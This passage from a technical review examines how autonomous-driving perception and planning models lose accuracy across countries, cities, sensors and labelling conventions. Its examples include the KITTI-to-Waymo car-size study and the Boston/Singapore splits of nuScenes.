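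A network trained on Indian streets can segment them as well as it segments Cityscapes images. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports that a network trained on both Cityscapes and IDD, the Indian dataset, scored 81.5% on Cityscapes and 82.5% on IDD, counting only the 19 Cityscapes classes. Adding the Indian images raised the Cityscapes score by a point.

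*MILE* (2026) found the opposite when it added BDD100K as a third dataset. The jointly trained network did worse than networks trained on one dataset each, which the paper attributes to differences between continents. BDD100K's labelling errors could also have contributed.

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, two older networks trained on Cityscapes lost less accuracy on IDD's Indian roads than in ACDC's Swiss bad weather. Newer networks lost less on both datasets, but the confidence scores of both older and newer networks became much less reliable outside Cityscapes.

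Some newer networks take class names as text, so they can also label objects that Cityscapes has no class for. In *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation*, Zhao, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained one of these networks, CAT-Seg, on only seven Cityscapes classes. It scored 50.0% on driving images with 58 classes, compared with 32.4% when trained on a far larger collection of everyday images with 171 classes.

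### Mapillary Vistas and pre-trained networks

Mapillary Vistas has 25,000 street images from around the world, taken with many kinds of camera, including phones. Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, list the scores of networks that trained on Cityscapes and used no images from the test datasets. These are four of them:

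| Method | Mapillary Vistas | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| IBN (2018) | 57.0% | 48.6% |
| HGFormer (2023) | 66.9% | 53.4% |
| Rein (2024) | 74.0% | 63.5% |
| SIFR (2026) | 78.5% | 67.6% |

SIFR, the method Bai and colleagues propose, combines two networks pre-trained on huge image collections, CLIP and DINOv2, and filters their features to suppress differences in style. Without the filtering and related additions, it still scores 76.2% on Mapillary, so most of the 21-point gain since 2018 comes from better networks and pre-training. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, also credits pre-trained networks with much of the recent progress. SIFR still reaches 72.0% on Mapillary when trained on video-game images instead of Cityscapes.

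All four methods do better on Mapillary's worldwide images than on BDD100K's American ones, which is further evidence that distance from Germany isn't the main factor. BDD100K includes many night images, and its dashboard cameras also capture reflections and raindrops on the glass. But Mapillary also includes European streets, and a network could average 78.5% on it while being much less accurate in some countries.

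Pre-trained LiDAR networks still do much worse in an unfamiliar city. *BhopalMLS* (2026) tested such networks on its dataset from Bhopal, India, after further training on SemanticKITTI's German scans. The best of them, Utonia, scored 77.1% on SemanticKITTI and 35.5% in Bhopal. Another, Concerto, fell from 75.1% to 12.3%. Each dataset kept its original resolution, so part of the drop may come from the scanner.

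## Train in Germany, test in the USA: car size as a source of detection error

A LiDAR detector has to estimate the full size of a car from points on its near side. From directly behind, the points show the car's width and height but not its length, so the detector relies on what it learned from the cars in its training data. Cars in another country may be a different size. When Wang and colleagues published their study in 2020, the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a Ford pickup about 5 metres long. In Germany it was the Volkswagen Golf, at about 4 metres. Wang and colleagues concluded that differences in car size were the main reason detectors failed when moved between German and American datasets.

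### Five datasets in one format

They converted KITTI and four newer datasets to KITTI's format, keeping only objects within 70 metres and in view of the front camera. The easy test covers unobstructed cars within 30 metres. They trained two LiDAR detectors on each dataset and tested them on all five. PointRCNN works on the points directly, while PIXOR first sorts them into a grid. These are PointRCNN's AP scores for easy cars, from above (BEV) and in 3D:

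| Test dataset | Recorded in | Main LiDAR | Trained on KITTI (BEV / 3D) | Trained on the test dataset (BEV / 3D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | two stacked, 32 beams each | 55.8% / 27.7% | 79.2% / 57.8% |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 32 beams | 47.4% / 13.3% | 73.4% / 38.1% |
| Lyft | Palo Alto | 40 or 64 beams | 81.7% / 51.8% | 90.2% / 87.3% |
| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | 64 beams, plus four other LiDARs | 45.2% / 11.9% | 90.1% / 85.3% |

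A detector trained on KITTI loses the most accuracy on Waymo, where its 3D AP is 73 points below that of a detector trained on Waymo. The drop is almost as large in the reverse direction, with a Waymo-trained detector scoring 13.1% in 3D on KITTI, compared with 82.5% for one trained on KITTI. Accuracy usually falls less between American datasets. For example, a detector trained on Lyft scores 64.7% on Waymo.

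PIXOR did even worse. Its BEV AP was 87.2% when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, whether KITTI or Waymo, but 28.3% when it was trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, and 9.8% the other way round. The number of LiDAR points caused part of the drop. When the researchers gave PIXOR the same number of points from every scan, its score from Waymo to KITTI rose to 28.6%, but its score from KITTI to Waymo fell to 13.4%.

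### Found but badly boxed

A detector can fail by missing a car or by drawing an inaccurate box around it. To find out which was happening, Wang and colleagues lowered the overlap with the true box (IoU) that a predicted box needs to count as correct. When they tested on KITTI, the scores rose quickly as the threshold fell from 0.7 and levelled off below 0.4. Below 0.4, the detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI, which means they were finding the cars but drawing inaccurate boxes around them.

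The researchers then took each predicted box that overlapped a real car with an IoU above 0.2 and replaced its size with the car's true size, leaving its position and heading unchanged. The KITTI detector's 3D AP on Waymo rose from 11.9% to 77.1%. With the same correction, the Waymo detector reached 86.2%, so the gap between them shrank from 73 points to 9. On nuScenes, the corresponding gap shrank only from 25 points to 13.

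This test shows that the error is in the box sizes, but not why the sizes are wrong. Sparse points or different labelling habits could also cause a detector to predict the wrong size.

### A German car in an American box

Sales figures that Wang and colleagues collected show how much damage the size difference alone can do. The average car sold in Germany was 1.49 metres high, 1.79 wide and 4.40 long. The American average was 1.75 × 1.93 × 5.15. Suppose a detector finds the German car and centres a box of American size on it perfectly. The car lies entirely inside the box, so the IoU is simply the smaller size divided by the larger:

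BEV IoU = (1.79 × 4.40) / (1.93 × 5.15) = 0.79

3D IoU = (1.49 × 1.79 × 4.40) / (1.75 × 1.93 × 5.15) = 0.67

At the usual threshold of 0.7, the same box counts as a correct detection in bird's-eye view (BEV) but as a miss in 3D. A detector that made this error on every car would have a perfect BEV score and a 3D score of zero.

The labelled boxes in the datasets differ even more. Putting the average KITTI car inside the average box from each of the others gives:

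| Dataset | Average car (height × width × length, metres) | BEV IoU with KITTI car | 3D IoU with KITTI car |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1.53 × 1.62 × 3.89 | 1 | 1 |
| Argoverse | 1.69 × 1.96 × 4.51 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| nuScenes | 1.73 × 1.96 × 4.64 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Lyft | 1.71 × 1.91 × 4.73 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Waymo | 1.79 × 2.11 × 4.80 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

A box the size of the average KITTI car doesn't overlap the average Waymo car enough to count as a correct detection, even in bird's-eye view (BEV), which fits the large drop in BEV AP. But size can't explain all of the error. Cars in Lyft and nuScenes have nearly the same average size, yet the KITTI-trained detector's 3D AP is 51.8% on Lyft and 13.3% on nuScenes.

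The table also shows that the average car size in a dataset can differ from the national average. KITTI's cars are on average half a metre shorter than those sold in Germany, and Waymo's are 18 centimetres wider than those sold in the United States. KITTI dates from 2011, when cars may have been smaller, and Waymo's "car" label includes trucks and other vehicles.

### Three ways to correct the size

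The main correction that Wang and colleagues propose is statistical normalization. It uses the average car size in the new place but no labelled scans from there:

1. Subtract the average height, width and length in the training data from those in the new place. From KITTI to Waymo, the differences are 0.26, 0.49 and 0.91 metres.
2. Add these differences to every labelled car box in the training data.
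3. Stretch or shrink the LiDAR points inside each box to fit its new size, and put them back in the scan.
4. Train the detector further on the altered scans.

The detector thus trains on German streets with cars of American size. Output transformation is simpler because it skips the extra training and adds the differences directly to the predicted boxes. The third option, fine-tuning, trains the detector further on ten labelled scenes from the new dataset. These are the results for easy cars:

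| Correction | KITTI to Waymo (BEV / 3D) | Waymo to KITTI (BEV / 3D) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% / 11.9% | 51.9% / 13.1% |
| Output transformation | 86.1% / 16.2% | 64.0% / 3.9% |
| Statistical normalization | 84.6% / 53.3% | 82.1% / 48.7% |
| Fine-tuning on ten scenes | 87.4% / 70.9% | 81.0% / 67.0% |
| Training on the test dataset | 90.1% / 85.3% | 88.0% / 82.5% |

Output transformation raises both BEV scores but worsens 3D detection when a detector trained on Waymo is tested on KITTI. Wang and colleagues explain that the detector already adjusts its boxes a little, because the points on a smaller car are closer together, so subtracting the full difference in average car size overcorrects.

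Suppose a Waymo detector predicts a box of 1.60 × 1.90 × 4.40 metres for an average KITTI car. The box is too large, but well below the Waymo average. If it is well placed, its 3D IoU is 0.72, which counts as a hit. Subtracting the average size differences between the datasets leaves 1.34 × 1.41 × 3.49 metres, which is too small in every dimension. The BEV IoU rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.78, but the 3D IoU falls to 0.68, a miss, because the correction also shrinks the height, which was nearly right.

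Fine-tuning on ten labelled scenes gives the best 3D scores in the table, 18 points above statistical normalization in both directions. The extra gain may not come from better car sizes, because those scenes also contain information about the new sensor and labelling habits. After fine-tuning on 20 labelled KITTI scenes, detectors trained on Lyft and Waymo matched one trained from scratch on 500.

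Statistical normalization is less practical than the table suggests, because the averages came from the test datasets' own labels. *MDT3D* (2023) points out that such statistics are rarely available. Wang and colleagues suggest using sales figures instead, and report that the results are only slightly worse. That is true on Lyft, where 3D AP falls from 73.3% to 69.9%, but on Waymo it falls from 53.3% to 22.8%. The sales figures make cars only 15 centimetres wider, while the average boxes in KITTI and Waymo differ in width by 49 centimetres, so for Waymo the size of the labelled boxes matters more than the size of the cars Americans drive.

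### Labels, weather and sensors also changed

Labelling rules differ between datasets, which directly affects the scores. Argoverse labels the Ford F-Series as a car, while nuScenes labels some of these pickups as trucks, so a detector that reports one as a car can be right in one dataset and wrong in the other. *An Empirical Study on Knowledge Transfer under Domain and Label Shifts* (2026) found a similar problem in classifying objects from LiDAR points. Classes that nuScenes separates but Waymo groups together had lower accuracy than classes defined the same way in both. According to *GBlobs* (2025), Waymo measures height from the road, while KITTI and nuScenes measure it from the point where the LiDAR is mounted, and detectors fail catastrophically if researchers don't correct for this.

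Weather is a less likely explanation for the drop between KITTI and Waymo. Waymo includes rain and KITTI does not, but a detector trained on Waymo still scores 85.3% there, so the scans are still usable. Detectors might, however, need rain in their training data. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on rainy recordings from Kirkland, a city near Seattle. Detectors trained on Waymo's main dataset did at least as well there as detectors trained on the Kirkland recordings. But the main dataset is much larger, which may have made up for any lack of rain.

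The sensors differ so much that cars in Waymo have about ten times as many points as cars in nuScenes. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the points inside the car boxes, and it identified almost perfectly which dataset each car came from. But this doesn't show that the sensor difference causes the detection errors.

### Changing only the LiDAR

Several later experiments change the sensor but keep the streets and labelling rules the same. Eskandar and colleagues removed beams from KITTI's scans. *LiDAR-CS Dataset* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) simulates several LiDARs in identical scenes, made by placing computer models of vehicles and people in scans of real surroundings. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) uses recordings of Japanese streets from two vehicles, a robotaxi with a roof LiDAR and a bus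 with LiDARs at the front, rear and corners. The table gives AP for cars. The scoring rules differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Change of sensor | Trained on the old sensor | Trained with data from the new sensor |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, 64 to 32 beams (PV-RCNN) | 77.6% | 81.5% |
| KITTI, 64 to 16 beams (PV-RCNN) | 54.1% | 72.7% |
| Simulated LiDARs, 64 to 32 beams (PV-RCNN) | 54.4% | 71.5% |
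| Robotaxi to bus (CenterPoint) | 72.0% | 75.0% |

Training on a different sensor from the one used in testing lowers scores by 3 to 19 points, far less than the 73-point gap between KITTI and Waymo. The number of beams only roughly predicts how well a detector transfers between sensors. In the simulated scenes, PV-RCNN trained on the 64-beam LiDAR scored 89.2% on that sensor and 88.9% on a 40-beam one, but only 54.4% on a 32-beam one.

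Results for cars may understate the problem. In Tanaka and colleagues' test, the robotaxi detector's AP for buses was 36.4%, compared with 86.6% for a detector trained on data from both vehicles. Fine-tuning the robotaxi detector on a tenth of the bus recordings raised its AP to 70.9%.

A worse LiDAR also lowers scores when the detector has trained on it. To separate this effect from that of a mismatch between training and test sensors, engineers at Bosch mounted high- and low-resolution LiDARs on the same car and recorded with both at once over 7,800 km in six European countries. In *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks*, Richter, Faion and colleagues (2022) report that a detector trained on the high-resolution LiDAR scored 25% higher, in relative terms, on that LiDAR than on the other one. Matching the training sensor to the test sensor improved AP by only 6%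 to 7%. The detector trained on low-resolution data even scored 11% higher on the high-resolution LiDAR than on the low-resolution one.

This helps explain why, in the 2020 study, PointRCNN trained on nuScenes scored higher in bird's-eye view on Waymo (78.8%) and Lyft (89.0%) than on nuScenes itself (73.4%). The better LiDAR in Waymo and Lyft more than made up for the change of dataset.

Sensor differences can matter more for segmentation, which involves no boxes. In *Domain generalization of 3D semantic segmentation in autonomous driving*, Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette (2022) trained networks on SemanticKITTI and removed half the beams from the test scans. SRUNet's mIoU fell from 58.6% to 54.0%, while CENet's, which first turns each scan into a flat image, fell from 58.8% to 39.1%. They also tested SRUNet on PandaSet, which recorded the same scenes with two types of LiDAR. It scored 44.2%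 with a rotating LiDAR like KITTI's and 22.2% with a forward-facing one that scans in a different pattern.

### Resizing the template

Eskandar and colleagues also tested the size explanation without retraining. Many detectors start from an anchor, a template box of typical car size, and predict how each real car differs from it. The researchers changed only the anchor size in SECOND, a detector trained on Waymo, and tested it on KITTI. Its 3D AP for cars rose from 16.4% to 66.8%.

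The new size came from trying different values on labelled KITTI data and keeping the best, so the result shows what is possible with local labels, which a car arriving in Germany would not have. The search also avoids the overcorrection that hurt the results of output transformation. From Waymo to nuScenes, where car sizes are similar but the LiDARs are very different, the same search raised AP only from 18.7% to 21.3%.

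The best anchor was always smaller than the one used in training, even when the test dataset had larger cars. Changing the anchor therefore corrects something besides the real difference in size, but the experiment doesn't show what.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

In *CornerPoint3D*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2025) found the size effect again when they trained detectors on Waymo and tested them on KITTI. SECOND scored 9.3% in 3D, and CenterPoint, which uses no anchors, scored 13.1%. Statistical normalization raised these scores to 55.5% and 56.7%, compared with 72.1% and 73.6% for the same detectors trained on KITTI. On nuScenes, normalization added less than 2 points to the scores of the detectors trained on Waymo.

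Both detectors are several years old, but CornerPoint3D, the new one that Zhang and colleagues propose, has the same weakness. It locates a car by its nearest corner instead of its centre, and scores 8.4% when trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI. It reaches 48.7% with an extra stage to refine the boxes and random resizing of cars during training.

Zhang and colleagues also question whether the full box should be scored, because a car mainly needs to know where the near sides of another vehicle are to avoid a collision. They propose a score of 1 / (1 + G), where G is the sum of three distances in metres. The first is between the nearest corners of the predicted and true boxes. The other two are from the neighbouring corners of the predicted box to the true near sides.

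When the German car is centred in an American box, G is 0.38 + 0.07 + 0.38 = 0.83, which gives a score of 0.55, a miss at the 0.7 threshold. If the box is the same size but its nearest corner is in the right place, G is 0 and the score is 1. The traditional score, BEV IoU, is 0.79 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the extra 75 centimetres of length extend towards the approaching car or away from it.

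By this measure, correcting the size helps less. When CenterPoint is trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, statistical normalization raises its AP from 9.5% to 24.9%, compared with 56.8% when it is trained on KITTI. Many boxes that now have an acceptable size are still slightly misplaced.

Developers still correct sizes explicitly in 2026. *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* cites the 2020 study as a reason to treat the sizes of trucks and pedestrians separately. The paper's detector trains on simulated roadside LiDAR scans and must work on real ones.

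*Geometric Refinement and Distributional Alignment for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR Detection* (2026) describes another roadside system that resizes the predicted boxes directly but avoids the mistake in output transformation. It matches confident predictions to labelled objects and takes the median ratio of true size to predicted size, rather than comparing dataset averages, so it measures only the error that remains after the detector's own adjustment. Real cars were typically 5.5% shorter and 9.5% narrower than their predicted boxes, while pedestrians' boxes were too small. Enlarging the pedestrian boxes by 12% raised their AP from 13.0% to 14.9%. That gain is small compared with those between KITTI and Waymo, and most of the errors here evidently had other causes.

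## nuScenes split by city: Boston and Singapore

nuScenes covers Boston and Singapore with the same sensor setup and labels, so researchers can train a model on scenes from one city and test it on scenes from the other. This is a cleaner test of location than moving a detector between KITTI and Waymo, where differences in sensors and labelling rules also contribute to the drop in accuracy.

### 1,000 short drives

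Caesar and colleagues recorded 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. The car's six cameras, five radars and LiDAR together covered all directions. The labelled boxes fall into 23 classes, and the survey *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) counts 1.4 million of them in 40,000 labelled frames, or two frames per second.

The standard split has 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing, and each part includes both cities. A model tested on Boston scenes has therefore already trained on Boston scenes, often from the same streets, so its score doesn't measure how well it would do in a new city.

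To measure that, researchers regroup the scenes by city. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for CityTransfer-Bench, a set of tests in which models train on Singapore and are tested on Boston. Of the 28,130 labelled training frames in nuScenes, 12,435 come from Singapore and 15,695 from Boston. The scenes cover only a few neighbourhoods: the Seaport in Boston, and One-North, Queenstown and Holland Village in Singapore.

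### What changes between the two cities

nuScenes covers two continents to vary the vehicles, vegetation, road markings, weather and traffic behaviour, according to *Camera-Radar Perception for Autonomous Vehicles and ADAS* (2023). Boston and Singapore also have different road layouts. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore, so oncoming cars appear on opposite sides of the front image.

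An experiment on another dataset suggests how much layout and driving habits matter on their own. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, which covers Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It also reports results for a planner, the software that chooses the car's path, trained only on Las Vegas data. This planner receives a map and a list of nearby objects instead of images, so façades, trees and lighting can't affect it. On a scale from 0 to 1, its paths scored 0.91 in Las Vegas, 0.57 in Boston, 0.41 in Pittsburgh and 0.28 in Singapore.

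Karnchanachari and colleagues attribute the Singapore result to left-hand traffic. That is probably part of the reason, but Pittsburgh drives on the right like Las Vegas, and the score there drops by 0.50, compared with 0.63 in Singapore. Pittsburgh's own customs about who goes first at a left turn may be one cause. Darkness and heavy rain can't have caused any of these drops, because nuPlan includes neither.

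nuScenes includes both, so an uneven spread of night and rain could distort a comparison between its cities. If most of the night scenes came from one city, part of the apparent city gap would really be a gap between day and night. The metadata give each scene's location and a short description that mentions rain or darkness, so researchers could count these scenes and balance the two halves. CityTransfer-Bench instead uses all the scenes from each city, and Qian and colleagues don't report how many of them show night or rain.

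### A camera detector from Singapore in Boston

For detection, CityTransfer-Bench uses StreamPETR, which places 3D boxes using the six cameras alone. For segmentation it uses a network that turns the camera images into a labelled map of the surroundings in bird's-eye view (BEV). These are the scores in Boston:

| Training data | Detection, mAP | Detection, NDS | BEV segmentation, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
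| Both cities | 16.45% | 34.82% | 76.01% |
| Singapore | 10.18% | 28.05% | 43.47% |
| Singapore, plus generated images in Boston style | 13.06% | 33.95% | 50.84% |
| Singapore, plus generated images in Singapore style | 11.24% | 32.01% | 46.12% |

The detector trained only on Singapore scores 6.3 points of mAP below the reference, a 38% drop. The reference score is strangely low, and the paper doesn't explain why. StreamPETR usually scores above 40% on the standard validation set. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing rows of the table than for judging how well a good detector would do in Boston.

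Some of the gap comes from having less data, because the Singapore detector trained on 44% as many labelled frames as the reference. A fairer reference would also use 12,435 frames, either from Boston or from both cities. When Qian and colleagues halved the real Singapore data but kept the generated images, mAP fell from 13.06% to 12.49%, and with a fifth of the real data it fell to 11.18%. These small drops suggest that quantity explains only a small part of the gap, although the generated images may have partly made up for the missing frames.

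The reference model may also have had an unfair advantage. The paper describes the test data both as all the Boston scenes and as a held-out Boston set. If it was all the Boston scenes, the reference model was trained on many of the images it was tested on.

NDS, the nuScenes detection score, shows what kind of errors the detector makes. It combines mAP with the accuracy of the boxes that match a real object:

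NDS = (5 × mAP + A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅) / 10

The five A values run from 0 to 1 and measure accuracy in position, size, heading, speed and attributes, such as whether a car is parked. Their average, calculated from the table, is 0.53 for the detector trained on both cities and 0.46 for the one trained on Singapore, so the boxes in the new city are less accurate as well as less reliable. Wrong car sizes lower this average but hardly affect mAP under the nuScenes matching rule.

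With the Boston-style images, the average rises to 0.55, slightly above the reference, but less than half of the mAP gap closes. The remaining difficulty is therefore mostly in finding objects without false alarms. However, the average covers only matched objects, and a detector that finds mainly the easy ones can have quite accurate boxes.

### Generating Boston-style images

The method that produces these images, CityGen, works as follows:

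1. A model that handles both images and text describes unlabelled photos of Boston, including such things as the buildings, light and vegetation.
2. The software takes a labelled Singapore scene and projects its lane lines and 3D boxes into each of the six camera views.
3. A diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, draws six new views that follow these outlines and match one of the Boston descriptions.
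4. The detector trains on the new images with the original Singapore labels, and then on the real Singapore images.

Adding generated images in Singapore style raises mAP by 1.1 points, so part of the gain doesn't depend on information about Boston. Using descriptions of Boston adds another 1.8 points. With images generated without any descriptions, the detector scores 10.32%, almost the same as when it is trained on real Singapore images alone. Detectors trained with images from other generators scored between 9.97% and 12.29%, and two of them did slightly worse than that baseline.

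The generated streets look like Boston but keep Singapore's lanes and left-hand traffic. This may explain why CityGen closes 46% of the gap in detection but only 23% in BEV segmentation, where the shape of the road matters more. The segmentation gap is also larger to begin with, perhaps partly because the reference model was trained on data from the same Boston streets.

CityGen uses no Boston labels to train the detector, but Qian and colleagues don't state which scenes they used to train the diffusion model. If they included Boston scenes with their boxes and maps, the generated images would contain more information about Boston than the text descriptions alone provide.

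### Segmentation from the USA to Singapore

Researchers have tested segmentation mostly in the other direction, from Boston to Singapore, and usually call it USA to Singapore. They use nuScenes-Lidarseg, which adds a class label to every point in the labelled LiDAR scans. Kreutz, Lemke and colleagues (2024), in *LiOn-XA*, list these mIoU scores for unadapted networks and their oracles in Singapore:

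| Input | Trained on Boston | Trained on Singapore (oracle) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 58.4% | 75.4% | 17.0 |
| LiDAR | 62.8% | 76.0% | 13.2 |
| Camera and LiDAR predictions combined | 68.2% | 79.6% | 11.4 |

Neither a shortage of data nor a change of sensor is likely to explain these gaps. Boston has more training frames than Singapore, and *UniD-Shift* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that both cities have the same sensor setup. The LiDAR network loses somewhat less than the camera network, as expected of a sensor that doesn't record colour or depend on daylight. Combining the two helps more without local training, adding 5.4 points to the LiDAR score for the Boston networks and 3.6 for the oracles, so the two Boston networks probably make different mistakes in Singapore.

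The gap is larger when the LiDAR also changes. A network trained on SemanticKITTI's German scans scores 54.9% on nuScenes-Lidarseg, 21 points below the oracle that Kreutz and colleagues list. They give the same oracle scores for both tests, although the test scans may differ, so the extra 8 points only roughly measure the combined effect of the new sensor and the different source country.

The paper's own method, LiOn-XA, uses unlabelled scans from Singapore and no camera. One network processes each scan as small 3D cells, and a second processes it as a flat image of distances. Training reduces disagreement between the two networks and uses discriminators to make their features and predictions more similar across the two cities. The 3D network reaches 69.7%, which closes about half of the gap. With an older set of labels for the same transfer, it scores 63.4% and the oracle scores 63.8%,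 so how much of the gap adaptation appears to close depends heavily on the labels.

Kreutz and colleagues also flip some of the training scans from left to right. Cars in a flipped Boston scan drive on the left, as they do in Singapore, so this common technique exposes the network to left-hand traffic without using any Singapore data. They don't report how much it helps.

The best combined score has since risen from 72.8% to 74.5%, which UniD-Shift reached in 2026. It separates the features that the camera and LiDAR share from those specific to each sensor, and combines the shared ones. Better networks probably account for much of its score. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts one at a time on nuScenes, the two new networks raised mIoU by 5.2 points and the new way of combining them raised it by 1.4. UniD-Shift is about 5 points below the table's oracle, which scores 79.6% but uses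 older networks. A network as strong as UniD-Shift would probably score higher than that oracle if it were trained with labels from Singapore, so the remaining city gap may be larger than 5 points.

### A new city compared with night and rain

nuScenes also contains night and rain scenes, so researchers can compare a change of city with a change of light or weather on the same dataset. *HierDAMap* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for bird's-eye-view (BEV) mapping. Its network uses six camera images to predict a top-down map of six classes: drivable area, crossings, walkways, stop lines, car parks and lane dividers. The table gives IoU for two classes and the mean over all six. The last column gives the results with the paper's unsupervised adaptation method added.

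| Trained on → tested on | Drivable area | Crossing | Mean, unadapted | Mean, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston → Singapore | 40.2% | 6.3% | 10.9% | 17.5% |
| Singapore → Boston | 44.7% | 2.6% | 11.9% | 16.6% |
| Day → night | 32.8% | 2.2% | 8.8% | 19.9% |
| Dry → rain | 67.1% | 29.5% | 34.2% | 36.8% |

In a new city, the network does almost as badly as at night and far worse than in rain. These are scores rather than drops in score, however, because Li and colleagues don't list an oracle for each condition. The rainy scenes come from the same two cities, and the network scores much higher on them than the 11% and 12% it gets in a new city, so the streets themselves are unlikely to be too hard. If the network could reach about 34% in each city after training there, the change of city would lower its score by more than 20 points.

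The rain test has an advantage in this comparison because the training data may include the same streets in dry weather, which would let the network recognize a junction instead of working out its shape. This can't happen in the city tests, where the network is tested on a city it wasn't trained on. Some of the night streets probably also appear in the daytime training data, but the night score is still the lowest of the four, which suggests that darkness is harder for this network than an unfamiliar city.

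The car park class slightly lowers the average night score. All five methods that Li and colleagues compare score 0.0% on car parks at night, perhaps because the night test scenes contain hardly any. Without that class, the unadapted network averages 10.6% at night and 13.0% from Boston to Singapore, so the night score is still lower.

In a second task, the network maps only road boundaries, crossings and lane dividers. It scores 16.8% in rain, 10.8% from Boston to Singapore, 6.5% at night and 6.4% from Singapore to Boston. Rain is still the easiest test, but by a smaller margin, and Singapore to Boston is about as hard as night. The score drops to 4.7% when the network trains on nuScenes and is tested on Argoverse, which has different cameras as well as different cities.

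Adaptation helps most at night, where it raises the mean score on the main task by 11 points, compared with 5 to 7 for a change of city. The method labels the new images using a large pre-trained network that recognizes objects and surfaces in ordinary photos. These labels may help more with identifying a dark road surface than with working out the layout of an unfamiliar junction partly hidden behind other cars.

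A better mapping network doesn't necessarily transfer better to a new city. PCT, an earlier method with larger images and a stronger starting network, scores 49.5% in rain, nearly 13 points above HierDAMap, but 15.7% from Boston to Singapore, almost 2 points below HierDAMap.

The scores for transfer from Singapore to Boston differ widely between the two BEV studies, with 43.5% in CityTransfer-Bench and 11.9% in HierDAMap. The studies use different networks, and the mean depends strongly on which classes it includes. HierDAMap's unadapted network scores 44.7% on drivable area but at most 11.5% on each of the other five classes. Qian and colleagues don't list their classes, but a mean mostly over road would be far higher than one that also included stop lines and car parks.

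### Planned paths in three Singapore districts

Errors in a new city also affect where the car would drive. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used only Boston data to train SparseDrive, which plans a path directly from camera images. They measured the average distance between its planned positions and the human driver's over the next three seconds. The error was 0.61 metres in Boston, compared with 1.06 in One-North, 1.08 in Queenstown and 1.32 in Holland Village, all in Singapore. The collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in the Singapore districts. Harder streets are unlikely to explain all of the increase, because *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error of 0.65 metres on the standard validation set for a small version of SparseDrive trained on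 both cities. Fang and colleagues reduced the Singapore errors to between 0.90 and 1.25 metres by adjusting the planner during the drive, partly by comparing its earlier plans with where the car actually went. In these recordings, the car's path came from a good human driver, but if the planner were in control, the path would mostly result from its own decisions.

### Why the two directions can differ

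Neither direction is harder in general. In HierDAMap's main task the network scores 1 point higher from Singapore to Boston than the other way round, but in the second task it scores over 4 points lower. The planners that Yasarla and colleagues tested disagree too. This table gives their average errors in metres:

| Planner and direction | Unadapted | After further training on local labels | Improvement |
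|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-T, Boston → Singapore | 1.245 | 1.193 | 0.052 |
| VAD-T, Singapore → Boston | 1.157 | 1.105 | 0.052 |
| SparseDrive-S, Boston → Singapore | 0.904 | 0.544 | 0.360 |
| SparseDrive-S, Singapore → Boston | 1.014 | 0.671 | 0.343 |

Without local training, VAD-T has a larger error in Singapore than in Boston, and the reverse is true for SparseDrive-S. But local labels reduce each planner's error by almost the same amount in both cities, so the difference between the two directions comes mostly from how hard each city is for that planner even after local training. A raw score in one direction combines this difficulty with the error added by changing cities.

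Differences in training data can also make transfer harder in one direction than the other. Boston has 26% more labelled frames, but Singapore's cover more districts. The cities may also differ in how common each class is. If one city had most of the night scenes, a model trained there would learn from both day and night, while a model trained in the other city would be tested on night scenes after little or no training on them.

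The cities differ more clearly in how many local labels the model needs. Yasarla and colleagues also gave SparseDrive-S a random 5% of the new city's training frames. In Boston this reduced the error from 1.014 to 0.767 metres, 72% of the improvement from using all the local frames. In Singapore it reduced the error only from 0.904 to 0.891 metres, 4% of the improvement. This may be because a small sample covers most of the streets in Boston's single area but not in Singapore's three districts.

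## nuScenes maps: how repeated streets inflate test scores

Street overlap in the standard nuScenes split matters most for mapping the road, because lanes and kerbs stay in place between drives, while cars usually move.

### Drawing a map while driving

A car can look up the lanes in a stored high-definition map, but only if someone has mapped the street, the map is up to date and the car knows exactly where it is. Online mapping doesn't need a stored map. A network uses the current camera images, sometimes with LiDAR, to draw the lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around the car, usually in an area 60 metres long and 30 metres wide.

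Each line in the drawing is a chain of points. It counts as correct if its average distance from a true line of the same class, called the Chamfer distance, is below a limit. For mapping, mAP averages the results over limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and over the three classes. A divider that runs parallel to the true one but 0.8 metres to the side is wrong at the 0.5 metre limit and correct at the other two.

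The labels are lines taken from a map of the city, so two drives past the same spot have the same lines, slightly shifted or rotated. A network could therefore score well by recognizing the place from its buildings and signs and reproducing the lines it learned there.

### Testing on streets outside the training set

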